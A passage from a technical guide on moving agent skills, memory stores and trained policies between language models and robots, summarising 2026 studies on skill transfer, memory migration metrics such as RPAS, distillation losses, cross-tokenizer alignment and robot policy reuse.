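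Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, also found that weaker models supplied more useful runs. Their benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks from six job roles in technology companies. Skills built from several models' runs led to 73.1 per cent accuracy on test tasks, compared with between 36.0 and 59.4 per cent for skills built from one model's runs. Belikova and colleagues do not say whether the mixed runs included the receiver's own. If they did, part of the benefit came from the receiver's own practice.

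Improving a skill with runs on several different tasks can also help, because the system has a chance to find what the tasks have in common, but it doesn't help with every system. Belikova and colleagues used several systems to improve skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, training on either one task or five. With a system called Hermes, scores on unseen tasks fell by 1.4 points after training on one task and rose by 18.0 after training on five. With EvoSkill, training on one task raised the score on that task by 14.9 points but lowered scores on unseen tasks by 2.7, and training on five tasks lowered scores on unseen tasks by 3.9.

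A borrowed skill may sometimes be better than any the receiver could make from its own experience. The spreadsheet skill that Yang and colleagues moved to Claude Code was better, but only by 1.4 points. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 results suggest that borrowing is more likely to help an agent that has never succeeded at a task. Both agents did worse with skills made only from failures than with no skill, so such an agent would probably do better with a skill made from another agent's successes.

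Skills can also fail to transfer between jobs. Belikova and colleagues tested this with a skill for handling PDFs. Project managers mostly needed summaries for executives, while data scientists needed to extract data. A version developed for project managers' tasks raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points, and a version for data scientists' tasks raised scores on theirs by 6.2. Swapping the versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The test covered only one skill and two roles, but the release skill could easily have the same problem if somebody used it for internal test builds.

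### Why some receivers lose so much

All four receivers in *SKILLREVISE* ran in Claude Code, so the change of harness alone can't explain why Opus kept 68 per cent of the gain and Kimi kept 18 per cent. Claude Code may suit Anthropic's own models best, although DeepSeek also did fairly well there.

Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they moved skills from Codex to Claude Code without changing the model. Their spreadsheet skill retained 102 per cent of its gain, and their mathematics skill retained 10 per cent. If unfamiliar tools were the main problem, the spreadsheet skill should have lost more than the mathematics skill, since spreadsheet work depends heavily on tools. A wrong tool name can still ruin an individual skill, but it doesn't explain why the mathematics skill lost more.

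*SKILLREVISE* attributes the differences to how well each receiver followed the sender's conventions for using tools and checking results. A general inability to follow written skills can't explain them, because Kimi solved 33 tasks and Qwen 26 with skills that GPT-5.5 had revised for them. Even if the extra attempts helped somewhat, the revisions probably added something that those models needed and GPT-5.5 did not, much like the steps that Lan and colleagues added for GPT-5.4-mini.

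An agent may also misuse a good skill or never open it. In the runs that Jiang and colleagues analysed, agents misapplied or ignored the skill 10.0 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of skills available to an agent from 5 to 100. The proportion of correct skills among those it used fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent, yet its success rate rose slightly, from 36.4 to 39.3 per cent. Success therefore doesn't prove that the agent used the inherited skill, and a tester should check the log to see whether it did.

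A skill can give the receiving agent a procedure it failed to find, but the agent still has to execute it. Opus and Kimi solved the same number of tasks unaided. With GPT-5.5's procedures, Opus solved 17 more, which suggests that it had mainly lacked the procedures. Kimi solved only three more, so it probably also needed help executing them.

This account fits the evidence on what skills do and don't improve. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to judge the runs, and it classified 65.7 per cent of skills as working by giving the agent a usable order of steps or checks, and only 4.5 per cent as working by supplying knowledge that the agent lacked. With skills, failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3 to 0.2 per cent of runs, but errors in algorithm logic fell only from 8.3 to 7.4 per cent.

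Ma and colleagues found a similar limit in chemistry. Skills raised scores for predicting reaction yields by an average of 16.1 points across six models, because the models could learn a procedure for checking what each ingredient did. Few models improved at predicting chemical properties, which depended more on knowledge. These agents used skills made from their own runs, but a borrowed skill probably has the same limits. Any competent agent can follow the release skill's instruction to check for a missing folder, but the skill can't include instructions for fixing a test that fails for a reason nobody has seen before.

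### When to adapt a skill rather than copy it

Copying a skill unchanged is reasonable if the receiver does clearly better with it than without it, fails few tasks it could already do, and will use the skill for the same job. Adapting the skill makes more sense if the receiver is a smaller model, the skill depends on one harness's tools, or the receiver's logs show the same step going wrong repeatedly.

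The owner can't know the retained gain without also producing a version of the skill fitted to the receiver. Ma and colleagues spent an average of 5.6 million tokens per skill on this, or about $8.20 at April 2026 prices. That is little for a routine an agent will run every week, but it may be too much for a job it will do only once.

When adapting a skill, it is sensible to change one thing at a time, starting with the easiest. The owner of the release skill could first replace the tool names and rerun the failed cases. If the second agent still fails, the owner could spell out the step where it goes wrong, or move that step into a script. If the agent fails even with exact commands, more text is unlikely to help, and the task may need a stronger model. Working in this order also lets the owner see what caused the failure, which a complete rewrite would hide.

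One round of revision may be enough. On the 86 tasks in *SKILLREVISE*, the first round produced at least half of the improvement from three rounds for each of the four receivers. Those revisions started from a first draft, so a skill that already works well elsewhere may have less room to improve.

Adaptation can also undo damage that a skill has caused. GPT-5.5 could update a table in a presentation without any skill, but its first skill led it to corrupt an unrelated cell, turning an exchange rate of 0.127 into an error value. With the revised skill, it passed. In two of the 86 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded without a skill but still failed after all the revisions. This happened because the method always returned some version of the skill, so an owner should keep the option of using no skill.

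If the owner decides to rebuild the skill from the logs, the skill's writer needs to know which runs succeeded. Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini CLI with skills written from three successful runs and two failed ones. It solved 74.6 per cent of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks when the writer had seen those outcomes and 40.0 per cent when it had not, which was worse than with no skill.

The adapted skill should then go through the gate again, on tasks that were not used to revise it. It should also have its own name or version, since a step added for the second agent may hinder the first.

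## Moving memories to a new model

The first release agent also has a memory store, with entries such as the one about version 2.3.1 and its missing templates folder. Unlike a skill, which somebody can write and test for other agents, a memory store grows one entry at a time, as whichever model is running writes notes for its own later use. When the owner upgrades the model, the new model inherits the whole store. If it can't use the store properly, the harness still loads the store and searches still return results, but the agent's answers get worse.

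### Writer, reader and embedder

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) divide remembering into four roles. The actor has the experience, the writer saves it as memory, and the reader uses that memory later. The embedder turns text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that software can search for entries whose vectors are close to the question's. One language model often acts, writes and reads, while a separate model does the embedding.

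A new model may interpret the old model's notes differently than the old model did. For example, "Checked the build as usual" is useful only if the new model can tell what the usual check was. Using a new model to write the notes also affects what gets saved. If it doesn't record that the templates folder is missing, no later model can recover that fact from the notes.

Switching to a new embedder leaves the stored text unchanged, but a search may miss the right entry because the new vectors are not comparable with the old ones. If both embedders produce vectors of the same length, the database accepts a mix of old and new vectors without an error.

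### Copying memories between assistants

Claude and Gemini both gained tools for importing memories in March 2026. Willison (2026) wrote about Anthropic's version on 1 March and noted that the feature "is a prompt". The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant and copies the answer into Claude's settings. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, announced a similar tool for Gemini on 26 March. With this tool, the old assistant writes a summary of the user's preferences. Android Authority pointed out that Gemini has no direct connection to the other services, so the user has to copy the text across.

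In its prompt, Anthropic asks the assistant to list every stored memory, with dates and in the user's own words where possible, without summarising, grouping or omitting anything. When the blogger DeepakNess (2026) ran it in Gemini, the answer included dated one-line facts, such as that the user owned a Raspberry Pi 4 and used the automation program n8n.

The old assistant selects which memories to list. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests switching ChatGPT to its Thinking mode for a more thorough answer, so the same stored memories can produce a more or less complete export depending on the mode. The export prompt ends with a question about whether the list is complete, but the same assistant answers it, so the answer is not an independent check.

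Claude then shortens the material again. It extracts "key information" from the pasted text and saves it as separate entries, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. It may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic also warns that imports are experimental and don't always succeed. The user can review the entries and add what is missing.

A summary usually keeps conclusions and loses the events behind them. If the release agent's store were summarized as "never reuses version numbers", the new model would have no record that 2.3.1 was already taken, or of whether the rule came from the registry refusing a number or from the owner's preference. Gemini users can avoid some of this loss by also uploading their full chat history as a ZIP file, which they can then search. At launch, Google offered both imports only to adults with personal accounts outside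 the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

### A common format for memory

Moving an agent's memory between storage systems is also difficult because each system has its own record layout and commands. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) compares this with databases, which became interchangeable because they all supported the query language SQL, whereas agent memory has no such standard.

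Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes one. The format has five operations: remember, recall, forget, merge duplicates and expire old entries. Each memory has one of four types: semantic (facts), episodic (events), procedural (how to do something) or emotional. In simplified form, a request to save one of the release agent's memories might look like this:

```
operation:   remember
agent_id:    release-agent
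type:        episodic
content:     Registry refused 2.3.1 a second time. Released as 2.3.2.
confidence:  1.0
source:      release log, 14 March
```

Munirathinam wrote adapters for five storage systems. Two of the systems, sqlite-vec and pgvector, have a dedicated place for each of these fields. The adapters for the other three, mem0, Letta and Cognee, have to put confidence, source and expiry date in general-purpose metadata or tags. Letta and Cognee can also lose some of the structure of other metadata.

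Of the 80 tests, 16 on each of five adapters, 68 passed, and Munirathinam skipped the other 12 because of known limitations. These limitations could matter in a migration. Letta and Cognee have no separate field for the user a memory belongs to, and the Cognee adapter can't delete an individual memory by its identifier. In three of the adapters, a request to expire memories matches every memory if it sets no conditions.

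memorywire is still a draft, and its rules allow incompatible changes until version 0.5. It also standardises only the fields around a memory. The content remains free text, so a perfect copy of a vague note is still vague.

A shared memory layer that connects to several harnesses may not help equally in all of them. Jayaram and colleagues ran the same layer in Claude Code, Codex, Claw Code and IBM Bob, but measured its benefit only with a GPT-4.1 agent on a benchmark of simulated apps. Memory raised the share of tasks that agent completed from 69.6 to 73.2 per cent. They list benchmarks for memory portability as future work.

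### Testing four formats with invented histories

Goyal and Ray ran a small test of this kind. They wrote 48 synthetic histories and 160 questions about each, covering plain facts, changes over time, contradictions, aliases and facts that the reader had to combine. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from training and had almost no chance of guessing them.

They compared four ways of storing each history:

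| Format | What the store keeps | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The full transcript | All of it |
| Retrieved passages | The transcript in chunks of about 512 characters | The eight chunks closest to the question |
| Notes | A model's summary, up to 128 KiB | The summary |
| Fixed-schema graph | Facts in a set form, such as "2.3.1 – lacks – templates folder" | Facts looked up through that structure |

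Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each wrote their own notes and graphs, then answered questions using both their own store and the other model's.

The main measure is retained performance after swap, or RPAS:

```
RPAS = (inherited − chance) / (own − chance)
```

"Inherited" is the new model's score with the old model's store, "own" is its score with a store it wrote itself, and "chance" is the score from guessing. In an invented example, a new model scores 60 per cent with its own store, 50 per cent with the inherited one and 10 per cent by guessing. RPAS is then (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.8, so the inherited store preserves 80 per cent of the model's above-chance performance. A value above 1 means that the inherited store works better than the model's own.

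RPAS is similar to the retained gain used earlier for skills, but it subtracts the score from guessing instead of the score with no memory. With random codes, these two scores are practically the same. A real agent may know a lot without its memory, so RPAS could make a useless store look good. The score with no memory is a safer baseline for such an agent.

Goyal and Ray also define cost-to-recover as the cost of the cheapest repair that raises the new model's score with an inherited store to a chosen percentage of its score with its own store. They use targets of 90, 95 and 99 per cent. If no repair they tried reaches the target, the cost is infinite.

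### What changed when the models swapped stores

| Store | Llama's score | Qwen's score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes by Llama | 37.62% | 33.91% |
| Notes by Qwen | 47.53% | 47.19% |
| Graph by Llama | 84.56% | 98.80% |
| Graph by Qwen | 84.45% | 98.78% |

On average, Qwen lost 13.28 percentage points when it read Llama's notes instead of its own, while Llama gained 9.91 points from reading Qwen's. This gives an RPAS of about 0.72 for Qwen and 1.26 for Llama. For the graphs, Goyal and Ray report an average change of +0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.04 of a percentage point, which is well within the margin of error.

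The table suggests that Qwen wrote better notes, since both models scored about 47 per cent with them. In an earlier calibration, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's only 64.5 per cent. Goyal and Ray instead describe the notes as strongly tied to the model that wrote them. Rewriting notes in the new reader's style didn't help. Scores fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes and by 4.2 when Llama rewrote Qwen's, although Llama's rewrite covered only 42 per cent of the intended notes.

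RPAS doesn't compare the upgraded agent with the agent before the upgrade, which matters to an owner. Llama scored 37.62 per cent with its own notes. If the owner replaced it with Qwen and kept those notes, the score would fall to 33.91 per cent, even though Qwen was much better at reading the full transcripts (about 91 per cent, against Llama's 71).

The graph's schema can explain its success. Goyal and Ray took it directly from the fields of the scripted events, so it had a place for everything the questions asked about. Real histories contain facts that no schema anticipated. The graph store was also larger than the notes, and the models read it differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

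To find out where information went missing, Goyal and Ray gave the reader the exact stored entry it needed, and then the original event:

```
retrieval loss = score with the right entry − normal score
writing loss   = score with the original event − score with the right entry
reading loss   = 100% − score with the original event
```

Notes scored 58.4 points below perfect, with 46.7 of those points lost in writing. Retrieved passages scored 45.0 points below perfect, with 36.4 lost in retrieval. Reading accounted for 8.1 points in each case. When an agent seems to forget things after moving to a new model, the cause will therefore often be how its memories were written or retrieved rather than the new model.

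### An index left half finished

Goyal and Ray tested an embedder upgrade by replacing version 1.0 of bge-large-en with version 1.5. With the old index, the readers answered 42.57 per cent of questions correctly. Re-embedding every chunk raised this by 11.90 points. An index with half its vectors from each version raised it by only 4.96 points, nearly 60 per cent less than full re-embedding.

Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the database gave no warning. The spaces were also fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.904 (1 would mean identical directions). Mixing unrelated embedders might do more damage.

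Even with the complete new index, the search found the necessary evidence only about 60 per cent of the time. Goyal and Ray deliberately used a simple search, without keyword matching or a second ranking step, and a better one would probably find more.

### Repairing a store after the move

Repairs that involved mechanical rebuilding were cheap. Re-embedding the chunks met the 90 per cent target in all 96 cases (48 histories in two directions) at about 1.3 cents per case. Rebuilding the graphs also met the target in all 96 cases, at almost no cost.

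Notes were much harder to repair. With only the old notes, the new model reached the target for none of the 48 histories in either direction. When it also had the raw history, Qwen repaired Llama's notes for 34 of 48 histories, at a median cost of $0.76 per success. Llama repaired none of Qwen's, because every attempt reached the output limit before it finished. A larger limit might have changed that result.

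Leaving Qwen's notes unrepaired may have been the better choice for Llama. In the main test, Llama scored higher on average with Qwen's notes than with its own, so the inherited notes already exceeded the 90 per cent target. The repair test used comparison stores built under separate budgets, so the scores from the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, an owner should check whether the old notes are good enough before paying for a model to rewrite them.

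### Two predictions that failed

Goyal and Ray fixed four hypotheses before collecting the main results and required each to show an effect clearly larger than 5 points. Two passed. A mixed index did 6.95 points worse than a complete one, and repair from raw history beat repair from notes alone by an average of 8.90 points.

The researchers' other two predictions were that notes would lose performance after a swap of writers and that notes would lose more than graphs. Both failed, with estimates of −1.47 and −1.51 points, slightly in the wrong direction. Each estimate averaged the two directions of migration, so Llama's gain cancelled Qwen's loss. An owner migrates in only one direction, so they get either the gain or the loss.

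The study stress-tested one pair of small models on scripted histories short enough to fit in their context windows. Larger models may write more complete notes, while real conversations could be harder to summarise. Goyal and Ray had planned to accept only notes that kept at least 90 per cent of the required evidence, but no setup achieved this, so they lowered the minimum to 60 per cent. The exact figures probably won't carry over to other systems, but missing evidence will affect any memory that a model has condensed.

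### When a memory contains advice

The questions in that study had definite answers, but an agent's memory store also contains advice, such as "installing in an empty environment catches missing files". Advice can be correct and complete and still not suit the model that receives it.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, gave two smaller models memories drawn from the runs of Qwen2.5-32B. These are average scores on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

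| Receiver | Nothing | Inherited | Own | MemCollab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 55.0% | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 36.3% | 45.6% | 53.9% |

Both models did better with memories from their own runs than with none, and worse with memories from the larger model. The effect varied by task and model. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the larger model's memories lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.7 to 34.1 per cent but raised Llama's from 29.3 to 34.1. On MATH500, they lowered Qwen's score from 52.2 to 50.6 per cent, a difference of only eight problems out of 500.

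Chang and colleagues think a memory mixes knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that produced it. The inherited memories also all came from a stronger model, so the gap in ability between the models could matter too, as it did for Lan and colleagues' spreadsheet instructions.

The proposed remedy, MemCollab, has both models attempt the same task. A summarising model compares a preferred run, normally a correct one, with the other run and writes rules about what to do and what to avoid, leaving out the details of the particular problem. In one probability problem, a model wrongly assumed that events were independent, and the resulting advice was to work through the dependent cases explicitly. At test time, an agent receives only rules that are for the same kind of task and came from comparisons it took part in.

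Rules from comparing Qwen2.5-7B's own runs raised its average to 67.5 per cent, and using a second model added about four points. For Llama, the same self-comparison gave 45.0 per cent, and the second model added almost nine points. MemCollab also needs new runs from the receiving model on tasks with checkable answers, so an owner can't use it with only an old memory file.

### What carries over best

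In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), Kim, Kang and colleagues studied how coding agents use memories from other kinds of programming work. They compared four forms of memory, from full command records to short "insights" that leave out file names and other details. With three attempts per task, GPT-5-mini's average success rate across six benchmarks was 52.3 per cent with no memory, 53.4 with command records and 56.0 with insights.

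GPT-5 then classified the cases in which insights had turned a failure into a success. The insights that helped were mostly about how to work and check the result, such as inspecting the code before editing it, respecting the required output format and writing a quick test. Algorithmic strategies accounted for only 5.5 per cent of the gains. In one case, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a large web framework, with the help of advice drawn from competitive programming problems to write small self-contained tests.

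Insights also moved between models, though the gains were small. These are averages over three benchmarks with one attempt per task:

| Receiver | Nothing | Inherited | Own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, from DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, from Qwen3-Coder | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, from GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, from GPT-5-mini | 40.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% |

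Inherited insights never lowered the average, unlike the memories that Chang and colleagues transferred. The insights' more general wording may explain this, but the models and tasks also differed. The gains were small and could easily disappear on another set of tasks, and scores on some individual benchmarks fell.

Kim and colleagues found three common ways for memories to cause failures. A memory could look relevant when the tasks had little in common, an agent could rely on a weak check and wrongly conclude that its work was correct, or an agent could apply a good practice where it didn't belong. In a C++ task, one agent tried to use file-writing code meant for R. More elaborate retrieval, in which a model chose among the candidate memories or rewrote them for the new task, worked less well than taking the closest matches.

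A search tool that always returns something can make such mistakes more likely. In Munirathinam's test of memorywire, eight queries had no relevant memory in the store, but the software returned results for all eight.

### A procedure for migrating the release agent's memory

The owner of the release agent could move its store in this order:

1. **Save the evidence before retiring the old model.** Keep a read-only copy of the store, the original logs and a record of which model and embedder produced each part. Logs may contain private data, so the copy needs restricted access and a deletion date. Jayaram and colleagues suggest a useful arrangement for everyday use, in which each short summary links to its full original. (Signing memories and tracing their lineage are separate precautions.)

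2. **Separate facts from advice.** Put facts that the agent must get exactly right, such as the version numbers the registry has accepted, into fixed fields, and fill those fields from the logs. Write advice as short, general instructions. Leave old commands in the logs, where the agent can look them up.

3. **Rebuild the whole search index if the embedder changes.** Build the new index alongside the old one and switch only when it is complete. If both have to run for a while, keep their vectors apart.

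4. **Test the actual move.** Run the three-way comparison, letting the new model write its own store from the same logs. Add the old model's score on its own store, because that is the performance the owner already had. Include questions that the store can't answer, to see whether irrelevant memories mislead the agent.

5. **Use a short test only to catch obvious failures.** Goyal and Ray found that 20 questions predicted the score on the other 140 with an average error of roughly 10 points. That is enough to stop a disastrous migration but not to approve one.

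6. **Find the fault before repairing anything.** If the new model fails, give it the correct entry. If it then succeeds, fix the search. If it still fails, give it the original log. Success at that point means the entry is missing something, and failure points to the model or the task.

7. **Repair from the logs, and keep the old store as an option.** Try the repair on a few histories first to make sure the model can finish within its output limit. Then test the old and repaired stores on the same questions and keep whichever does better.

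## Moving a trained policy to a different model or robot

The release agent's logs can also serve as training data for the second agent's model, which may then learn to release packages without a skill file or stored notes.

### Why weights rarely fit another model

If both agents use the same base model, the owner can simply copy the trained weights or the adapter. Between different models, copying usually fails, as *SkillFM* noted for adapters. The arithmetic of LoRA, a common type of adapter, shows why. LoRA adds a correction to a matrix of weights, *W*:

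```
W′ = W + BA
```

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and *A* might have 64 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter then stores about 520,000 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million. A model whose layers are 3,584 numbers wide has no matrix of the right size to add *BA* to. It may also have a different number of layers, and its first and last layers depend on its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write.

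Even if two models have layers of the same size, a correction fitted to one is close to noise in the other, because models trained separately use the same positions in a layer for different purposes. The owner therefore has to transfer the behaviour through examples, which is called distillation.

### Distillation step by step

1. **Collect.** The teacher attempts many tasks, and the harness logs every thought, action and observation.
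2. **Filter.** The developer removes bad runs.
3. **Train.** The student learns to produce the teacher's thoughts and actions.
4. **Test.** The student attempts new tasks in the harness where it will work.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, followed this procedure with Qwen2.5-32B as the teacher. It attempted 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, using code and a search tool. The researchers collected one run per question, dropped those with wrong answers, and trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the rest. These are average scores on eight sets of test questions, six of them from sources that the training had not used:

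| Student | Untrained, with tools | Untrained, without tools | Trained on the teacher's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.5% | 33.2% | 39.9% |
| 3B | 21.2% | 29.2% | 33.6% |
| 1.5B | 7.9% | 20.3% | 28.0% |
| 0.5B | 1.8% | 11.0% | 19.2% |

The teacher scored 46.0 per cent with tools. Much of the students' apparent gain came from learning to use the tools, since the three smallest had done better without them before training. Each student gained between 3 and 8 points over its better untrained score, with or without tools. The main comparison includes no student trained on its own successful runs, so it doesn't show how much the students would have gained from practice alone. The smallest model, at least, had very few successes to learn from.

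Students also pick up the teacher's habits. On one mathematics test, the teacher solved 69.2 per cent of problems as an agent and 79.2 per cent by ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Kang and colleagues therefore made the teacher begin each run with the first step of its ordinary reasoning. This raised the 7B student's average to 42.3 per cent, but students trained this way looked things up less often, which may make them more likely to invent facts.

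The filter determines which habits transfer. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, removes runs with wrong final answers, malformed output or citations that nothing in the run supports. The owner of the release agent should also remove runs that skipped the tests and succeeded by luck.

### What each loss needs from the teacher

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the desired behaviour. Kang and colleagues used a loss for imitating actions:

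```
imitation loss = − Σₜ log p_S(rₜ, aₜ | x, earlier turns)
```

Here *p*_S is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's thought *r* and action *a* at turn *t*, given the task *x* and everything that happened before that turn. The observations stay in the student's context but don't count towards the loss, because the environment produces them.

The alternative is to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

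```
matching loss = (1/L) Σₙ D( p_T(next token) ‖ p_S(next token) )
D( p_T ‖ p_S ) = Σ p_T log( p_T / p_S )
```

*L* is the length of the text, and *D* measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The version shown, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, adds up the differences over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a teacher has just finished a build and gives an 80 per cent probability to installing it in an empty environment and 20 per cent to rerunning the tests. The student gives each 50 per cent. If the log shows an installation, the imitation loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the student learns nothing about the alternative from that run. The matching loss is 0.19, and it reaches zero only when the student matches both of the teacher's probabilities.

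Imitation needs only the text of the teacher's runs, so it works with old logs and with models available only through a company's website. Probability matching needs the teacher's probabilities and, in its basic form, a vocabulary shared by the teacher and student. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom provide full probabilities. Some also forbid customers to train other models on the outputs and may try to detect such training.

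### Mistakes the teacher never made

A student that has only seen the teacher's runs may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. If the teacher always chose a new version number, its logs don't show what to do after the registry rejects an old one. The student may try the same number again, which takes it further from anything in its training. A student that has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, and never recovers, would finish a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. Filtering out runs that contain mistakes can make this worse, so runs where the teacher made a mistake and then recovered are especially worth keeping.

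On-policy distillation addresses the problem by letting the student act and having the teacher score what it does. *UOPD* (2026) calls it the dominant recipe among distillation methods. In the loss below, *h* is the history that the student's own actions have produced:

```
on-policy loss = average, over the student's own runs, of
                 Σₜ D( p_T(aₜ | hₜ) ‖ p_S(aₜ | hₜ) )
```

*TurnOPD* (2026) explains that the teacher must run throughout training, because it has to respond to histories the current student has just created. An owner who has kept only the old model's logs can't use this method.

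On-policy distillation also has a weakness in long tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, trained small Qwen models on simulated household tasks with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. For students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the divergence from the teacher grew during training and the success rate fell almost to zero. Some larger students learned, but their divergence still rose from turn to turn within a run. After enough mistakes, the student reaches situations the teacher would rarely reach, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern, which longer training did not remove.

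Wang and colleagues therefore started with short runs and lengthened them:

```
k = k_start + ⌊n / η⌋
```

At training step *n*, the student acts for at most *k* turns, and *η* sets how slowly that limit grows. In a second version, the teacher's actions from a successful run bring the task close to completion and the student finishes it, taking over earlier as training continues. These schedules improved results by up to 18 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The researchers also report that students beat the teacher by up to 14 points on hard tasks, but the teacher had failed these tasks in ten attempts, so even a few successes would have beaten it.

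Other methods keep full-length runs but change the teacher's role. *UOPD* uses the teacher's uncertainty about the student's proposed action to decide when to intervene. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) varies how strongly the teacher's signal influences the student at each turn.

A few well-timed corrections may train an agent better than complete demonstrations. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for the physical world, describes a method called RE-0. In this method, a teacher finds the student's earliest harmful step and proposes a code patch. The patch becomes training data only if it improves results in repeated runs from the same simulated moment. A student trained on three patches succeeded in 46 of 50 new versions of a stacking task, compared with 3 of 50 after training on eight successful teacher demonstrations. Each result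 comes from a single training run, and the patches had also passed a stricter test than the demonstrations, so the timing of the corrections may explain only part of the difference.

A student can also keep learning without the teacher if software can check whether it succeeded. In another case from the survey, a model called CaPtain solved 55.4 per cent of simulated robot tasks after imitation and 73.8 per cent after reinforcement learning on its own attempts. For the release agent, this would require a private test registry where failed releases do no harm.

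### When teacher and student use different vocabularies

Two models may split the same word into different tokens. If the teacher reads "templates" as "temp" and "lates" while the student reads it as "templ" and "ates", their next-token probabilities refer to different pieces of text. Imitation avoids this problem because the student can split the logged text in its own way, but probability matching needs a way to align the two models' tokens.

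*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models assign to chunks of text both can express. If the teacher splits "templates" into two pieces with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the whole word has a probability of 0.40. If the student's pieces have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.4, its probability for the word is 0.10, which training should raise. The method outperformed earlier ones in distilling a large mathematics model into a smaller general one.

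A single number for the word says nothing about which other words the teacher considered. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) identifies losses of this kind in several methods:

| Method | What it compares | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| FuseLLM | Tokens paired by similar spelling | Accuracy, since the pairs are approximate |
| Universal Logit Distillation | Probabilities ranked from highest to lowest | Which token each probability belongs to |
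| Approximate likelihood matching | Probabilities of matching chunks | How likely each alternative token was |

Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026), in *X-Token*, instead mapped one vocabulary to the other using spelling rules, and training can refine this map. In all four pairings of teachers and students, the method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared. Adding a teacher with complementary strengths gained another 1.3 points. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) takes a more exact approach, calculating the probability of a text under another model's vocabulary. It covers vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, a common method.

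Another option is to give both models the same vocabulary first. *TokAlign* (2025) did this and found that matching token probabilities then worked significantly better than training on the teacher's sentences. That suggests token probabilities contain useful information that an owner with only text logs lacks. However, average accuracy on language tests doesn't show how a student will behave after twenty tool calls, so an owner would still have to test it as an agent.

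### When the body changes too

A robot's trained policy turns camera images into movements, so it depends on the robot's joints, grippers and cameras. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), researchers took a movement recorded on UR5 arms and replayed it on a simulated ALOHA, a different two-armed robot. The arms collided with the object and knocked it out of place. UR5 demonstrations were still useful as guidance. When a policy trained for ALOHA could look them up, its success rate on new tasks rose from 9.0 to 31.5 per cent without any change to its weights.

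A policy depends less on a particular robot's body if its actions describe where the gripper should go instead of how each joint should turn. *EgoWAM* (2026) uses a shared space of gripper movements to train one policy on data from robots whose arms have six or seven joints. Each robot's controller then calculates the joint angles.

A trained policy can fail when the scene changes. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a policy whose success rate fell from 77.8 to 1.9 per cent when the simulator varied textures, lighting, table height and clutter. The strongest trained policy in the paper's comparison fell from 81.5 to 41.8 per cent. The paper's own system, which stores what it learns as text, fell only from 83.6 to 83.2 per cent. But the comparison leaves out policies trained on varied scenes, and the text-based system needs about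 55 calls to a large model per attempt.

The same text also moved to another robot. A model practised on a simulated ALOHA and wrote a "Task Memory" for each task, covering the steps, the objects' roles and instructions such as where to hold a handle. A checking program rejected any memory that contained coordinates from a particular scene. For a real two-armed PiPER robot, Fang and colleagues changed the coordinate system and the settings for the arms and grippers, and did no further practice. These are the results:

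| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Press a bell | 10 of 10 |
| Lift a roller with both arms | 7 of 10 |
| Move a playing card away | 7 of 10 |
| Stack two bowls | 6 of 10 |

Most failures came from misaligned grippers and errors in measuring depth. The robot couldn't revise its plan during an attempt, which may have lowered the scores. Fang and colleagues did not test the PiPER without the memories, or with memories from its own practice. In a separate simulation of ten tasks, the model scored 68.0 per cent with a memory containing only the instruction and 78.5 per cent with the full memory. The model's general ability may therefore account for much of the success on the real robot.

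### Reusing programs on another robot

Li and colleagues' survey includes cases where a skill was transferred as a program. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) introduced RECENT, a system that rewrites only the parts of a program that depend on the robot's body. When RECENT regenerated whole programs instead, its success rate fell from 83.33 to 26.67 per cent. The paper also describes a transfer between real robots, in which a program for a seven-joint Franka arm was adapted for a six-joint UR7e to scan and bag shopping.

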